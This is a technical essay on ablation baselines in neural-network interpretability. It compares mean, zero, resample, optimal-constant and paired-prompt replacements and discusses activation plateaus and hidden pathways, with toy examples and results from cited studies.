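When researchers ablate many components at once, they can take the replacement activations from different inputs or all from the same one. Using the same input keeps the replaced components consistent with each other. Suppose 100 heads each write +1 or −1 along the same direction and always agree, so their sum is +100 or −100. Using one input for all the heads preserves this, but using a separate input for each gives a sum of about 0 ± 10, which never occurs when the network runs normally.

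Causal scrubbing takes all the supposedly unimportant inputs to one component from the same random text, and those to a different component from another text. The team considered several choices reasonable, but gave two arguments in the appendix against sampling every input separately. First, researchers can rewrite a network as an equivalent one with different parts, which would change what sampling separately means. Second, the inputs to each component should keep some of the correlations they have in training, although the team was not sure which ones matter.

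Matching the correlations between activations does not fully replace taking them all from the same input. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares taking several heads' activations from one input with generating them from a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, and warns that the generated activations may not be natural states. For the two units that always agree, such a Gaussian would keep the agreement but produce values like (0.3, 0.3).

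Taking all the replacement activations from the same input x′ helps if later layers respond to how the replaced components combine, but it doesn't make those components fit better with the ones left alone. That fit improves only if the researcher replaces more of the network. Once every component's activation comes from x′, the network is running on x′, so its state is normal but the experiment no longer tests any particular component.

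Even for one component, there are several ways to choose an activation from another input. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used three methods to resample the features of sparse autoencoders: drawing from all of a feature's recorded values, including zeros; drawing from its positive values only, leaving zeros unchanged; and drawing from its positive values at similar positions in the text. For one type of autoencoder trained on GPT-2, the first method gave a very different top 50 features from the other two.

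### The pull towards a particular wrong answer

A real activation also contains information about the input it came from. Miller and colleagues re-tested a circuit, a set of components and connections that Pythia 2.8B supposedly uses to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, the right sport had the highest score for 33% of athletes with mean ablation and 0% with resample ablation. In their blog post, they explain that random guessing among three sports would give 33%, while resampling pushes the model towards one particular other sport.

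The 0% depends on how the replacement inputs were chosen. If they had been random athletes from three equally common sports, about a third would have played the right sport, and accuracy would have been about 33% again. Researchers use "resample" both for random draws and for replacements chosen to have a different answer. Li and Subramani, for example, define it as taking the activation from a paired prompt altered to have a different right answer. That activation is real, but it is chosen to mislead the model. This may be one reason why *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* found that accuracy on language tasks fell 19.6 points with activations from an alternative input, compared with 6.2 points with means.

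A score of 33% also does not establish that the mean is neutral, because a model that answered "baseball" for every athlete would get the same score if the sports were equally common.

A commenter on the post asked whether there was any reason to use mean ablation other than to approximate resampling with less compute. One of the researchers replied that a single resampled run takes no more compute than a run with the mean, and that the mean is preferable in one respect because resampling biases the model towards a particular corrupt output. The commenter had been imagining averaging the results over all the alternative inputs, which takes more compute. On this view, mean ablation and a single resampled run both approximate the average effect with less compute.

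That seems right when the researcher wants to know the average effect. More draws would remove the error of a single draw, but not the error of using the mean. However, averaging doesn't remove the push towards a wrong answer. In the language example, two thirds of the draws push the model towards a wrong language, and the average loss of 3.08 includes that damage. A model that couldn't tell which of the three languages the text was in could spread its probability evenly and get a loss of 1.10. The average loss under resampling therefore overstates the harm of removing the information without putting wrong information in its place.

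Replacing an activation with the average of n randomly drawn ones is resample ablation when n = 1 and approaches mean ablation as n grows. The expected squared distance from the original is (1 + 1/n) tr Σ. Miller and colleagues suspect that the shift from resampling to averaging explains why their name-prediction scores rose with the number of prompts in the mean. An average over a few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names, whereas an average over many only destroys the information about the name.

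Sampling components together best preserves the correlations between them, but it also strengthens the pull on later layers. In the example with 100 heads, the effects of separate sources mostly cancel out, while a shared source makes all 100 heads favour the same answer, which may be wrong.

### Why McGrath and colleagues chose resampling

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared zero, mean, noise and resample ablation in *The Hydra Effect* and called resampling "probably the most principled". They argued that because every replacement is a naturally occurring set of activations, resampling is more likely to preserve features such as the few coordinates that are far larger than the rest. They added that researchers can choose which inputs to draw from, and so hold fixed properties that would otherwise confound the result.

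Their experiments support the need for many draws. They ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family while it completed factual statements, using activations from 15 other prompts each time. Averaged over the prompts, the ablated layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred answer fell to about zero, as intended, but the effect of individual replacements varied substantially.

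The same experiments weaken the argument from the three modules. When McGrath and colleagues resample-ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and some late MLPs that normally lower the preferred answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score, although the model had been trained without dropout. So resampling can also make an important component look unimportant, even though the replacement activations are real.

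One of their toy models suggests how. In it, a later component adds nothing if an earlier component's value matches the input, and supplies the missing value if it doesn't. The later component therefore responds to a mismatch between two activations, and resampling creates mismatches even when each activation is normal by itself. They did not establish what the real layers respond to.

Their main reason therefore holds for the ablated layer's output but not for the state of the whole network. It is still a reason to prefer resampling to the mean when the distribution of a component's activations has gaps or rare extreme values, because the mean is then atypical even for that component alone.

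### Normality without a normal state

Resample ablation preserves the distribution of a component's activations, so no single activation has to represent the rest. Similarly, if a city gets 20 mm of rain on one day in ten and none on the others, someone could describe its normal weather by giving the proportions of wet and dry days, without picking one day as normal.

On this view, individual activations can still be normal, as the three real states of the language component are, but we no longer assume that one of them, or some point between them, is *the* normal state from which the others deviate.

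The split of an activation into a mean and a deviation, a(x) = μ + δ(x), still applies under resampling, even though resampling has no fixed reference point. Each alternative input x′ gives its own difference, a(x) − a(x′), and these differences average to a(x) − μ, which is δ(x). So wherever the later computation is linear, the average effect of resampling equals the effect of mean ablation, and a researcher can use the mean without treating it as a state of the network.

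Where the computation is nonlinear, resampling gives the researcher a range of outputs instead of one. The average of these outputs can be as unrepresentative as the mean activation was. For example, the model doesn't give each language a probability of one third after any of the draws, even though that is the average. Unlike with the mean activation, later layers don't compute on this average, so it can't send the network into an unfamiliar state, but it can still mislead a reader who takes it for the model's typical behaviour.

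The idea of a neutral state, in which the component provides no information, is harder to give up. People often want to know what a model would do if it did not know the language of a text. But no input leaves the three-state component uncertain, so the network's normal behaviour may not show what the model would do in that case.

Giving up the single state also makes the choice of reference distribution more important, since nothing else defines what is normal. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a fixed program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One attention head depends on position information, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the connection that carries it appears unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it, so the connection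 appears essential. The researchers conclude that which result is right depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

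## Whether an atypical replacement changes what the network does

How atypical a replacement is doesn't determine whether it changes the network's output. If the later layers don't use a component, replacing it with its mean has no effect, however atypical the mean is. If they use the square of a neuron that swings between +3 and −3, replacing the neuron with its mean of 0 changes the result completely. Even ordinary values can do harm. On one much-studied task, replacing activations with real ones from other inputs hurt performance more than using the mean, and a third kind of replacement hurt it far less than either.

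### Losing information and receiving false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt a model's performance. In deletion, the later layers lose what the component contributed about the current input. In spoofing, the replacement supplies false information. For example, inserting an activation from a French text while the model processes an English one makes the model treat the English text as French. A replacement can also conflict with the activations of the untouched components, giving the later layers a combination they were not trained to handle.

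An ablation is meant to measure deletion alone. In the earlier example of the component that marks a text's language, resampling gave an average loss of 3.08, while a model that spread its probability evenly over the three languages had a loss of 1.10. Both models have lost the same information, so the whole difference comes from spoofing.

Li and Janson argue that it is more useful to ask whether a replacement changes what the network does than whether it puts the network off-distribution. The other neurons in a layer nearly determine any one neuron's value, so almost any replacement creates a combination that the network never produces. Requiring an on-distribution state is too strict, because later layers may treat the new value just like the old one. It is also too lenient, because a real activation from another input can still give later layers wrong information about the current one.

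### The constant that does the least damage

Their alternative, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant a\* that keeps the model's output as close as possible to its normal output:

a\* = the value of a that minimises E L(M(X, a), M(X))

Here M(X) is the normal output on input X, M(X, a) is the output when the component is fixed at a, and L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 if they are identical. There is no formula for a\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

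No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower expected loss than a\*. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is fixed at a. If a researcher draws a replacement A at random, independently of the input, the expected loss is E g(A). This is an average of values of g, and a\* minimizes g, so E g(A) is at least g(a\*). The argument covers zero, the mean, peak ablation and resampling, but not the centroid of the input's own group, which depends on the input.

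All these replacements are independent of the input, so they remove all the information the component carried about it. Li and Janson conclude that any loss above that of the optimal constant, a\*, must come from false information. They don't claim that a\* itself adds no false information, since every possible value of a component might convey something to the later layers. The definition of a\* doesn't require it to be typical, to lie in a dense region of activations, or to be a value the component ever takes.

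They measured the loss for all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied. The "paired prompt" row uses the activation from the same sentence with different names. This replacement depends on the input, but many researchers trust it more than any other when they can construct it.

| Replacement | Average loss over the 156 components | Optimal constant's loss as a share of this one, median component | Rank correlation with the paired-prompt results |
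|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11% | 0.59 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Activation from a random input | 0.0559 | 18% | 0.83 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.91 |
| Activation from a paired prompt | 0.0296 | 89% | 1 |

Resampling raised the loss more on average than using the mean did, even though resampled activations are real and the mean may never occur. For the median component, switching to the optimal constant also removed a larger share of the loss from resampling than of the loss from using the mean. The mean was still far from the optimal constant, and on this task most of the loss measured with either baseline did not come from losing information.

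The two loss columns weight the components differently. For the median component, the loss from the optimal constant is 89% of the loss from a paired prompt. Averaged over all components, it is only 12%, because a few components with very large losses dominate the averages.

### Why resampling should cost twice as much as the mean

The distances explain part of this result. The loss L is zero when the replacement equals the real activation a(x), and it cannot go lower, so it has no slope there. For small changes it is therefore approximately quadratic:

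L ≈ ½ (a − a(x))ᵀ H (a − a(x))

The matrix H describes how strongly the output responds to changes in each direction. Suppose H is the same for every input. Averaging over the reference distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, gives

mean ablation: ½ tr(HΣ)

resample ablation: tr(HΣ)

zero ablation: ½ tr(HΣ) + ½ μᵀHμ

Resampling causes exactly twice as much error as using the mean, whichever directions the later layers respond to. The reason is the same as with squared distances.

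The measured figures are near this prediction, but they test it only loosely. Dividing the median shares, 33.0% by 17.7%, suggests that the loss from resampling is about 1.9 times the loss from using the mean. However, the median component may differ between the two columns, so 1.9 need not be the typical ratio between the two losses. The average losses give a ratio of 1.4, as one would expect if the loss grew in proportion to distance instead of its square, because a resampled activation is typically √2 times as far from the original as the mean is. But the components with the largest losses dominate those averages, and the small-change approximation is least reliable for them.

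The quadratic model clearly fails on another point. It implies that the mean is the best constant, while the measured optimum costs a third as much for the median component. One possible reason is that the output is more sensitive to the component on some inputs than on others. If H varies with the input, the best constant becomes a weighted mean:

a\* = (E Hₓ)⁻¹ E[Hₓ a(x)]

The best constant replacement gives more weight to inputs where the output is more sensitive to the component. Suppose a component is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, and replacing its value a(x) with a gives a loss of ½h(a − a(x))², where h is 9 when the component is +1 and 1 when it is −1. The average loss is 2.5 for the mean, 0, and 5 for resampling. The best constant, 0.8, has an average loss of 0.9, which is 36% of the mean's and 18% of resampling's. These shares are close to the measured 33% and 18%, but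 they depend on the sensitivities I chose, so the example shows only that unequal sensitivity could produce such figures. The component never takes the value 0 or 0.8. The best constant has a lower loss than the mean because it is closer to +1, where the output is more sensitive, and not because it is more typical.

Li and Janson give a matching condition for the mean to be optimal. With squared error as the loss, the later computation must be linear in the activation, with a slope that may differ between inputs but must be independent of the activation. In the example, the slope and the activation change together, so the condition fails.

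### Optimal constants in larger experiments

The gap between baselines widens when researchers ablate most of a network at once. Li and Janson searched for the circuit of 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections that best preserved the model's behaviour on the name task when they ablated the rest. The loss with optimal constants was 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. Resampling gave about three times the loss of means, more than the quadratic model predicts. Each method had its own best circuit, so these differences reflect the choice of circuit as well as the baseline.

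Circuits that people had identified by hand also looked better with optimal ablation than with the other baselines. On the name task, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-identified one. With the other baselines, automatic search found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less loss. Li and Janson take this as a sign that false information from the ablated components had made the hand-identified circuits look bad.

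Some of the improvement may instead come from information about the task that the replacement constants acquired in training. Each component has one constant, used at every token position, and in GPT-2 small these constants contain about 19,000 numbers, trained to keep the loss on this one task low. A mean also preserves whatever is constant across the task, but it is not tuned to do so.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used optimal constants as one of several baselines in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task. They scored how closely circuits of many sizes reproduced the full model's behaviour, where 0 is perfect. The results below come from circuit searches that used the same approximate method and differed only in the baseline.

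| Model and task | Mean | Optimal constant | Paired prompt | Random circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, names | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

On the name task, the optimal constant was no better than the mean at finding the right parts of GPT-2 small, and only slightly better for Qwen. The benchmark favours paired prompts, because Mueller and colleagues also used them to switch off the rest of the model in the final evaluation. They chose paired prompts partly because components then take only values they really produce. To save computation, they trained the constants once, separately from the search for circuits. Their result concerns which connections a baseline picks out, and doesn't settle which baseline most accurately measures how much worse the model performs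 without a component.

### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues proved that swapping coordinates between real activations eventually produces an unnatural one unless the activations fill a box. They also asked when such unnatural activations matter. For three common interventions, they found that the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

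Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, a change v with Wv = 0 has no effect on the result. More generally, any change that leaves the output the same for every relevant input is harmless to a claim about the output, though it may still undermine a claim about what happens between the activation and the output. Grant and colleagues therefore judge harm relative to the claim the experiment is meant to support.

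Other departures activate what they call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are silent on natural inputs. They illustrate this with a small circuit that reads an activation of four numbers, (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄), and has three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a₁ + 0.25a₂ + 0.5a₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, a₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)

The circuit answers "A" if the sum of its units is greater than zero and "B" otherwise. Each class has two real activations. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the difference between the two class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

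| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Real A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Real B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Real B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Mean of the two As, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

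The intervention works in both cases. But for the first B it works only through unit 3, which is silent on all four real activations, so we learn nothing from its success about how the circuit normally recognises an A. An atypical replacement can also have effects that appear only when the context changes. When Grant and colleagues added a layer that combines the units with a context signal, the same intervention gave an A for weak signals and a third class, C, for stronger ones. On real activations, signals of that strength would not have produced a C.

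The last row of the table is directly relevant to mean ablation. With the same weights, the network classifies the mean of the two A activations as a B, because each real A passes the threshold of one unit but their average passes neither threshold.

Grant and colleagues suggest two safeguards: moving altered activations back into the convex hull of the natural ones, and checking whether silent units have switched on. The mean of the As passes both, because a mean always lies in the convex hull of the activations it averages, and this one switches on no unusual unit. It produces exactly the same pattern of unit activity as a real B, so nothing about it would be abnormal as input to the later layers.

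### Distance does not identify the harmful cases

Grant and colleagues left open how to tell harmful departures from harmless ones in a real network, where nobody knows which pathways are hidden. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made the question testable by planting hidden pathways. They added 24 artificial units to each of four language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to two 7-billion-parameter models. The units stayed inactive on every prompt in the experiment, leaving the models' behavior unchanged, but responded when an intervention pushed later activations beyond their natural range. Liu and Chen could then switch the units off to check whether an intervention had depended on them.

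They ran 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". An intervention succeeded if the model switched to the other answer. They then tested whether an altered activation's distance from the nearest natural ones could identify the successes that depended on planted units. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task for every model and type of pathway, and at most 0.62 on the "is"/"are" task.

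A score below 0.5 means that the ranking was backwards, with the successes that worked through the wrong mechanism closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change in the activation alter the answer, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger one. Whatever the reason, an activation that looked normal where the researcher inserted it was no more reliable as evidence.

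In their own test, they look at the later layers instead. They rerun the model with every later neuron held within its range on natural inputs with the same answer, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. When planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their ranges, the score was between 0.82 and 1.00.

It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unnatural, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. An improved version, which moves each layer's activations towards nearby natural combinations, scored 0.73 to 0.90 in six of the eight model-task pairs, but only 0.48 and 0.57 in the other two.

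This is also the difficult case for mean ablation. Setting the whole residual stream to its mean gives each later neuron an ordinary input, but the combination of inputs across neurons is abnormal. Checking each neuron's range separately could miss the problem.

In the unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of the successful standard interventions, such as swapping in whole activations or adding differences between means. The same test caught 80–94% of the planted cases with neurons outside their ranges, but no more than 2.6% of those with unnatural combinations. So hidden pathways that push neurons outside their ranges seem rare on these tasks, but the result is almost no evidence about pathways that rely on unnatural combinations. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen used a search method to find a direction that changes the answer, excluding the most obvious directions.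 The test flagged about 30% of that method's successes on the "is" and "are" task.

Search methods also found the planted pathways readily. On the pronoun task, when the planted units drove individual neurons outside their ranges, a search trained on the modified models relied mainly on those units in 81–100% of its successes. Optimal ablation might find such pathways too, because it also uses gradient descent to look for a vector with the desired effect on the output. Liu and Chen did not test optimal constants, but if a constant kept the loss low by activating a pathway that the model never normally uses, optimal ablation would understate how much the model relies on the component.

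### Plateaus around real activations

Another way to test whether atypicality matters is to move an activation gradually and watch when the output changes. Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research did this in 2024 with GPT-2 small, on ten-token passages of web text. He rotated the residual stream at the last token after the first layer in random directions, keeping its length constant. The output hardly changed until the angle reached about 40°. He calls this flat region an activation plateau.

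GPT-2's output began to change immediately in response to small changes to a vector drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real activations. GPT-2 responds quite differently to small changes around real activations. Yet the Gaussian vector lies about as far from the mean as a real activation, and it would pass as typical on density, Mahalanobis distance and a check of the shell. GPT-2's response therefore depends on some property of real activations that the mean and covariance do not capture.

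Heimersheim had a theoretical reason to expect plateaus. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere slightly with each other, and the network needs some way to suppress these small errors. He also warned that the result may have a trivial explanation, and that it could mean only that GPT-2 behaves strangely off-distribution.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with 1,000 perturbations for each type of starting point. They measured how far the final layer's activation moved rather than how much the output probabilities changed. The probability curve started flat and then rose suddenly even when they moved the final activation directly in a straight line, so its shape might come from the measure itself. The distance still rose most slowly around real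 activations, but it rose steadily from the start. They also assembled synthetic activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder to imitate real ones, but the distance rose no more slowly around these than around the Gaussian draws.

In larger models, the plateaus appear to be separate regions with sharp boundaries. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books. For each pair, they mixed the two activations after the first layer in 50 proportions, from all of one to all of the other, and measured how far the final activation moved. In trained OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the final activation typically moved little near either end and jumped near the middle.

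The jump became sharper with model size and with further training, and models with random weights showed an almost straight line. Patching after the seventh layer instead of the first gave a smoother curve that still had a jump. Pairs of prompts with similar meanings also gave nearly straight lines, which Janiak and colleagues take to mean that the two activations lie in the same region. They found similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

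### Whether the mean lies on a plateau

The midpoint of each of these paths is the mean of two real activations, and for unrelated prompts it is about where the output changes fastest. This resembles what Wurgaft and colleagues found when they moved an activation in a straight line between two weekdays. But a mean over thousands of inputs is not on the line between any pair of them. The three plateau experiments started from real, synthetic or Gaussian activations, and none used the mean itself.

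The published distances allow a rough estimate of how far the mean is from a typical activation. At this point in GPT-2 small, activations have a length of about 56. The average distance between two activations is about 40 according to Giglemiani and colleagues and about 50 according to Heimersheim. The mean is closer by a factor of √2, so it would be about 28 to 35 from a typical activation. If all activations have the same length, the angle between the mean and a typical activation would be about 30° to 39°.

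That would put the mean just inside the 40° plateau, but the distances in the final layer suggest otherwise. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the final activation changed fastest after a move of about 21 towards another real activation, or about 26 towards a Gaussian draw, so a move of 28 or more would be past the steepest point. Heimersheim has also become less confident that the difference between these two kinds of direction is real, so the mean could be on either side of the boundary. A researcher could find out with existing methods by moving each activation towards the mean in small steps and recording the output.

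Whether the mean is typical matters less if the researcher ablates only one component. If a component contributes a share s of the stream's variance, independently of the rest, replacing its output with its mean moves the stream by about √s times the stream's typical distance from its mean. For a component that contributes 1% of the variance, the move is about 3, far less than the 21 at which the output changed fastest. For one that contributes half, it is 20 to 25. On this estimate, replacing a single head's output with its mean usually moves the stream too little to leave the plateau, whether or not the head ever outputs its mean, but ablating most of the network can move it far enough.

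The estimate assumes that the component's output points in an average direction. A component that matters to the task may write along a direction to which the network's output is unusually sensitive, so a small change could have a large effect. If that effect came from losing the component's information, it would still be the one the researcher wants to measure.

### When baselines disagree

When two baselines give different results, the more atypical one is not necessarily the cause. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, zeroing one attention head in layer 12 cut the activation of a sparse-autoencoder feature that detects repeated words by 57%, while fixing the same head at its mean raised the activation by 7%. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether one would conclude that this head drives the feature, though the example comes from a single layer of one model.

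Zero is probably further from anything the head normally outputs, which may explain the difference. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require atypical behaviour, is that zero ablation also removes the head's mean. A feature that relies on a constant contribution from the head will then activate less, even if the later computation is linear.

Mean ablation cannot change the feature's average activation if the feature depends linearly on the head's output and the researcher computes the mean over the same inputs and token positions on which they measure the feature. The deviations that ablation removes then average to zero, however strongly the head controls the feature on individual inputs. To detect that control, the researcher has to compare the feature with and without ablation on each input separately.

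The baselines often agree. Mean and zero ablation gave nearly the same results in the work of Li and Subramani and of Kryvosheieva and colleagues. In Li and Janson's comparison on GPT-2 small, the mean and resampling both ranked components with a correlation of 0.83 to the ranking from paired prompts, although resampling raised the average loss 1.4 times as much as the mean did. Either baseline may therefore be adequate for a study that needs only the order of importance, but may not be for one that reports how much a component contributes.

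Many experiments use only one baseline, which leaves open whether an atypical replacement changes what the network does. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched for attention heads that specific skills depend on, in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They set randomly chosen groups of heads to zero, measured accuracy, and used regression to estimate the effect of each head. Zeroing as few as five heads lowered performance on the relevant skill by up to 60%, while unrelated benchmarks changed little. For example, zeroing the five heads identified for mathematics greatly reduced scores on two mathematics tests.

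This selectivity is some evidence that the zeros are not simply breaking the network, since a value that generally disrupted the later layers would probably have hurt the other benchmarks too. It is weaker evidence about the size of the change, because a head's usual output may be further from zero on mathematics problems than elsewhere, in which case setting it to zero would change it more on mathematics.

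The ambiguity is greater for the heads that Bair and colleagues call universal, whose removal severely damages many skills. These heads may perform a computation that every task needs, or they may only add a large constant vector that later layers depend on. In the second case, zeroing the heads would do great damage, but fixing them at their mean would do little.
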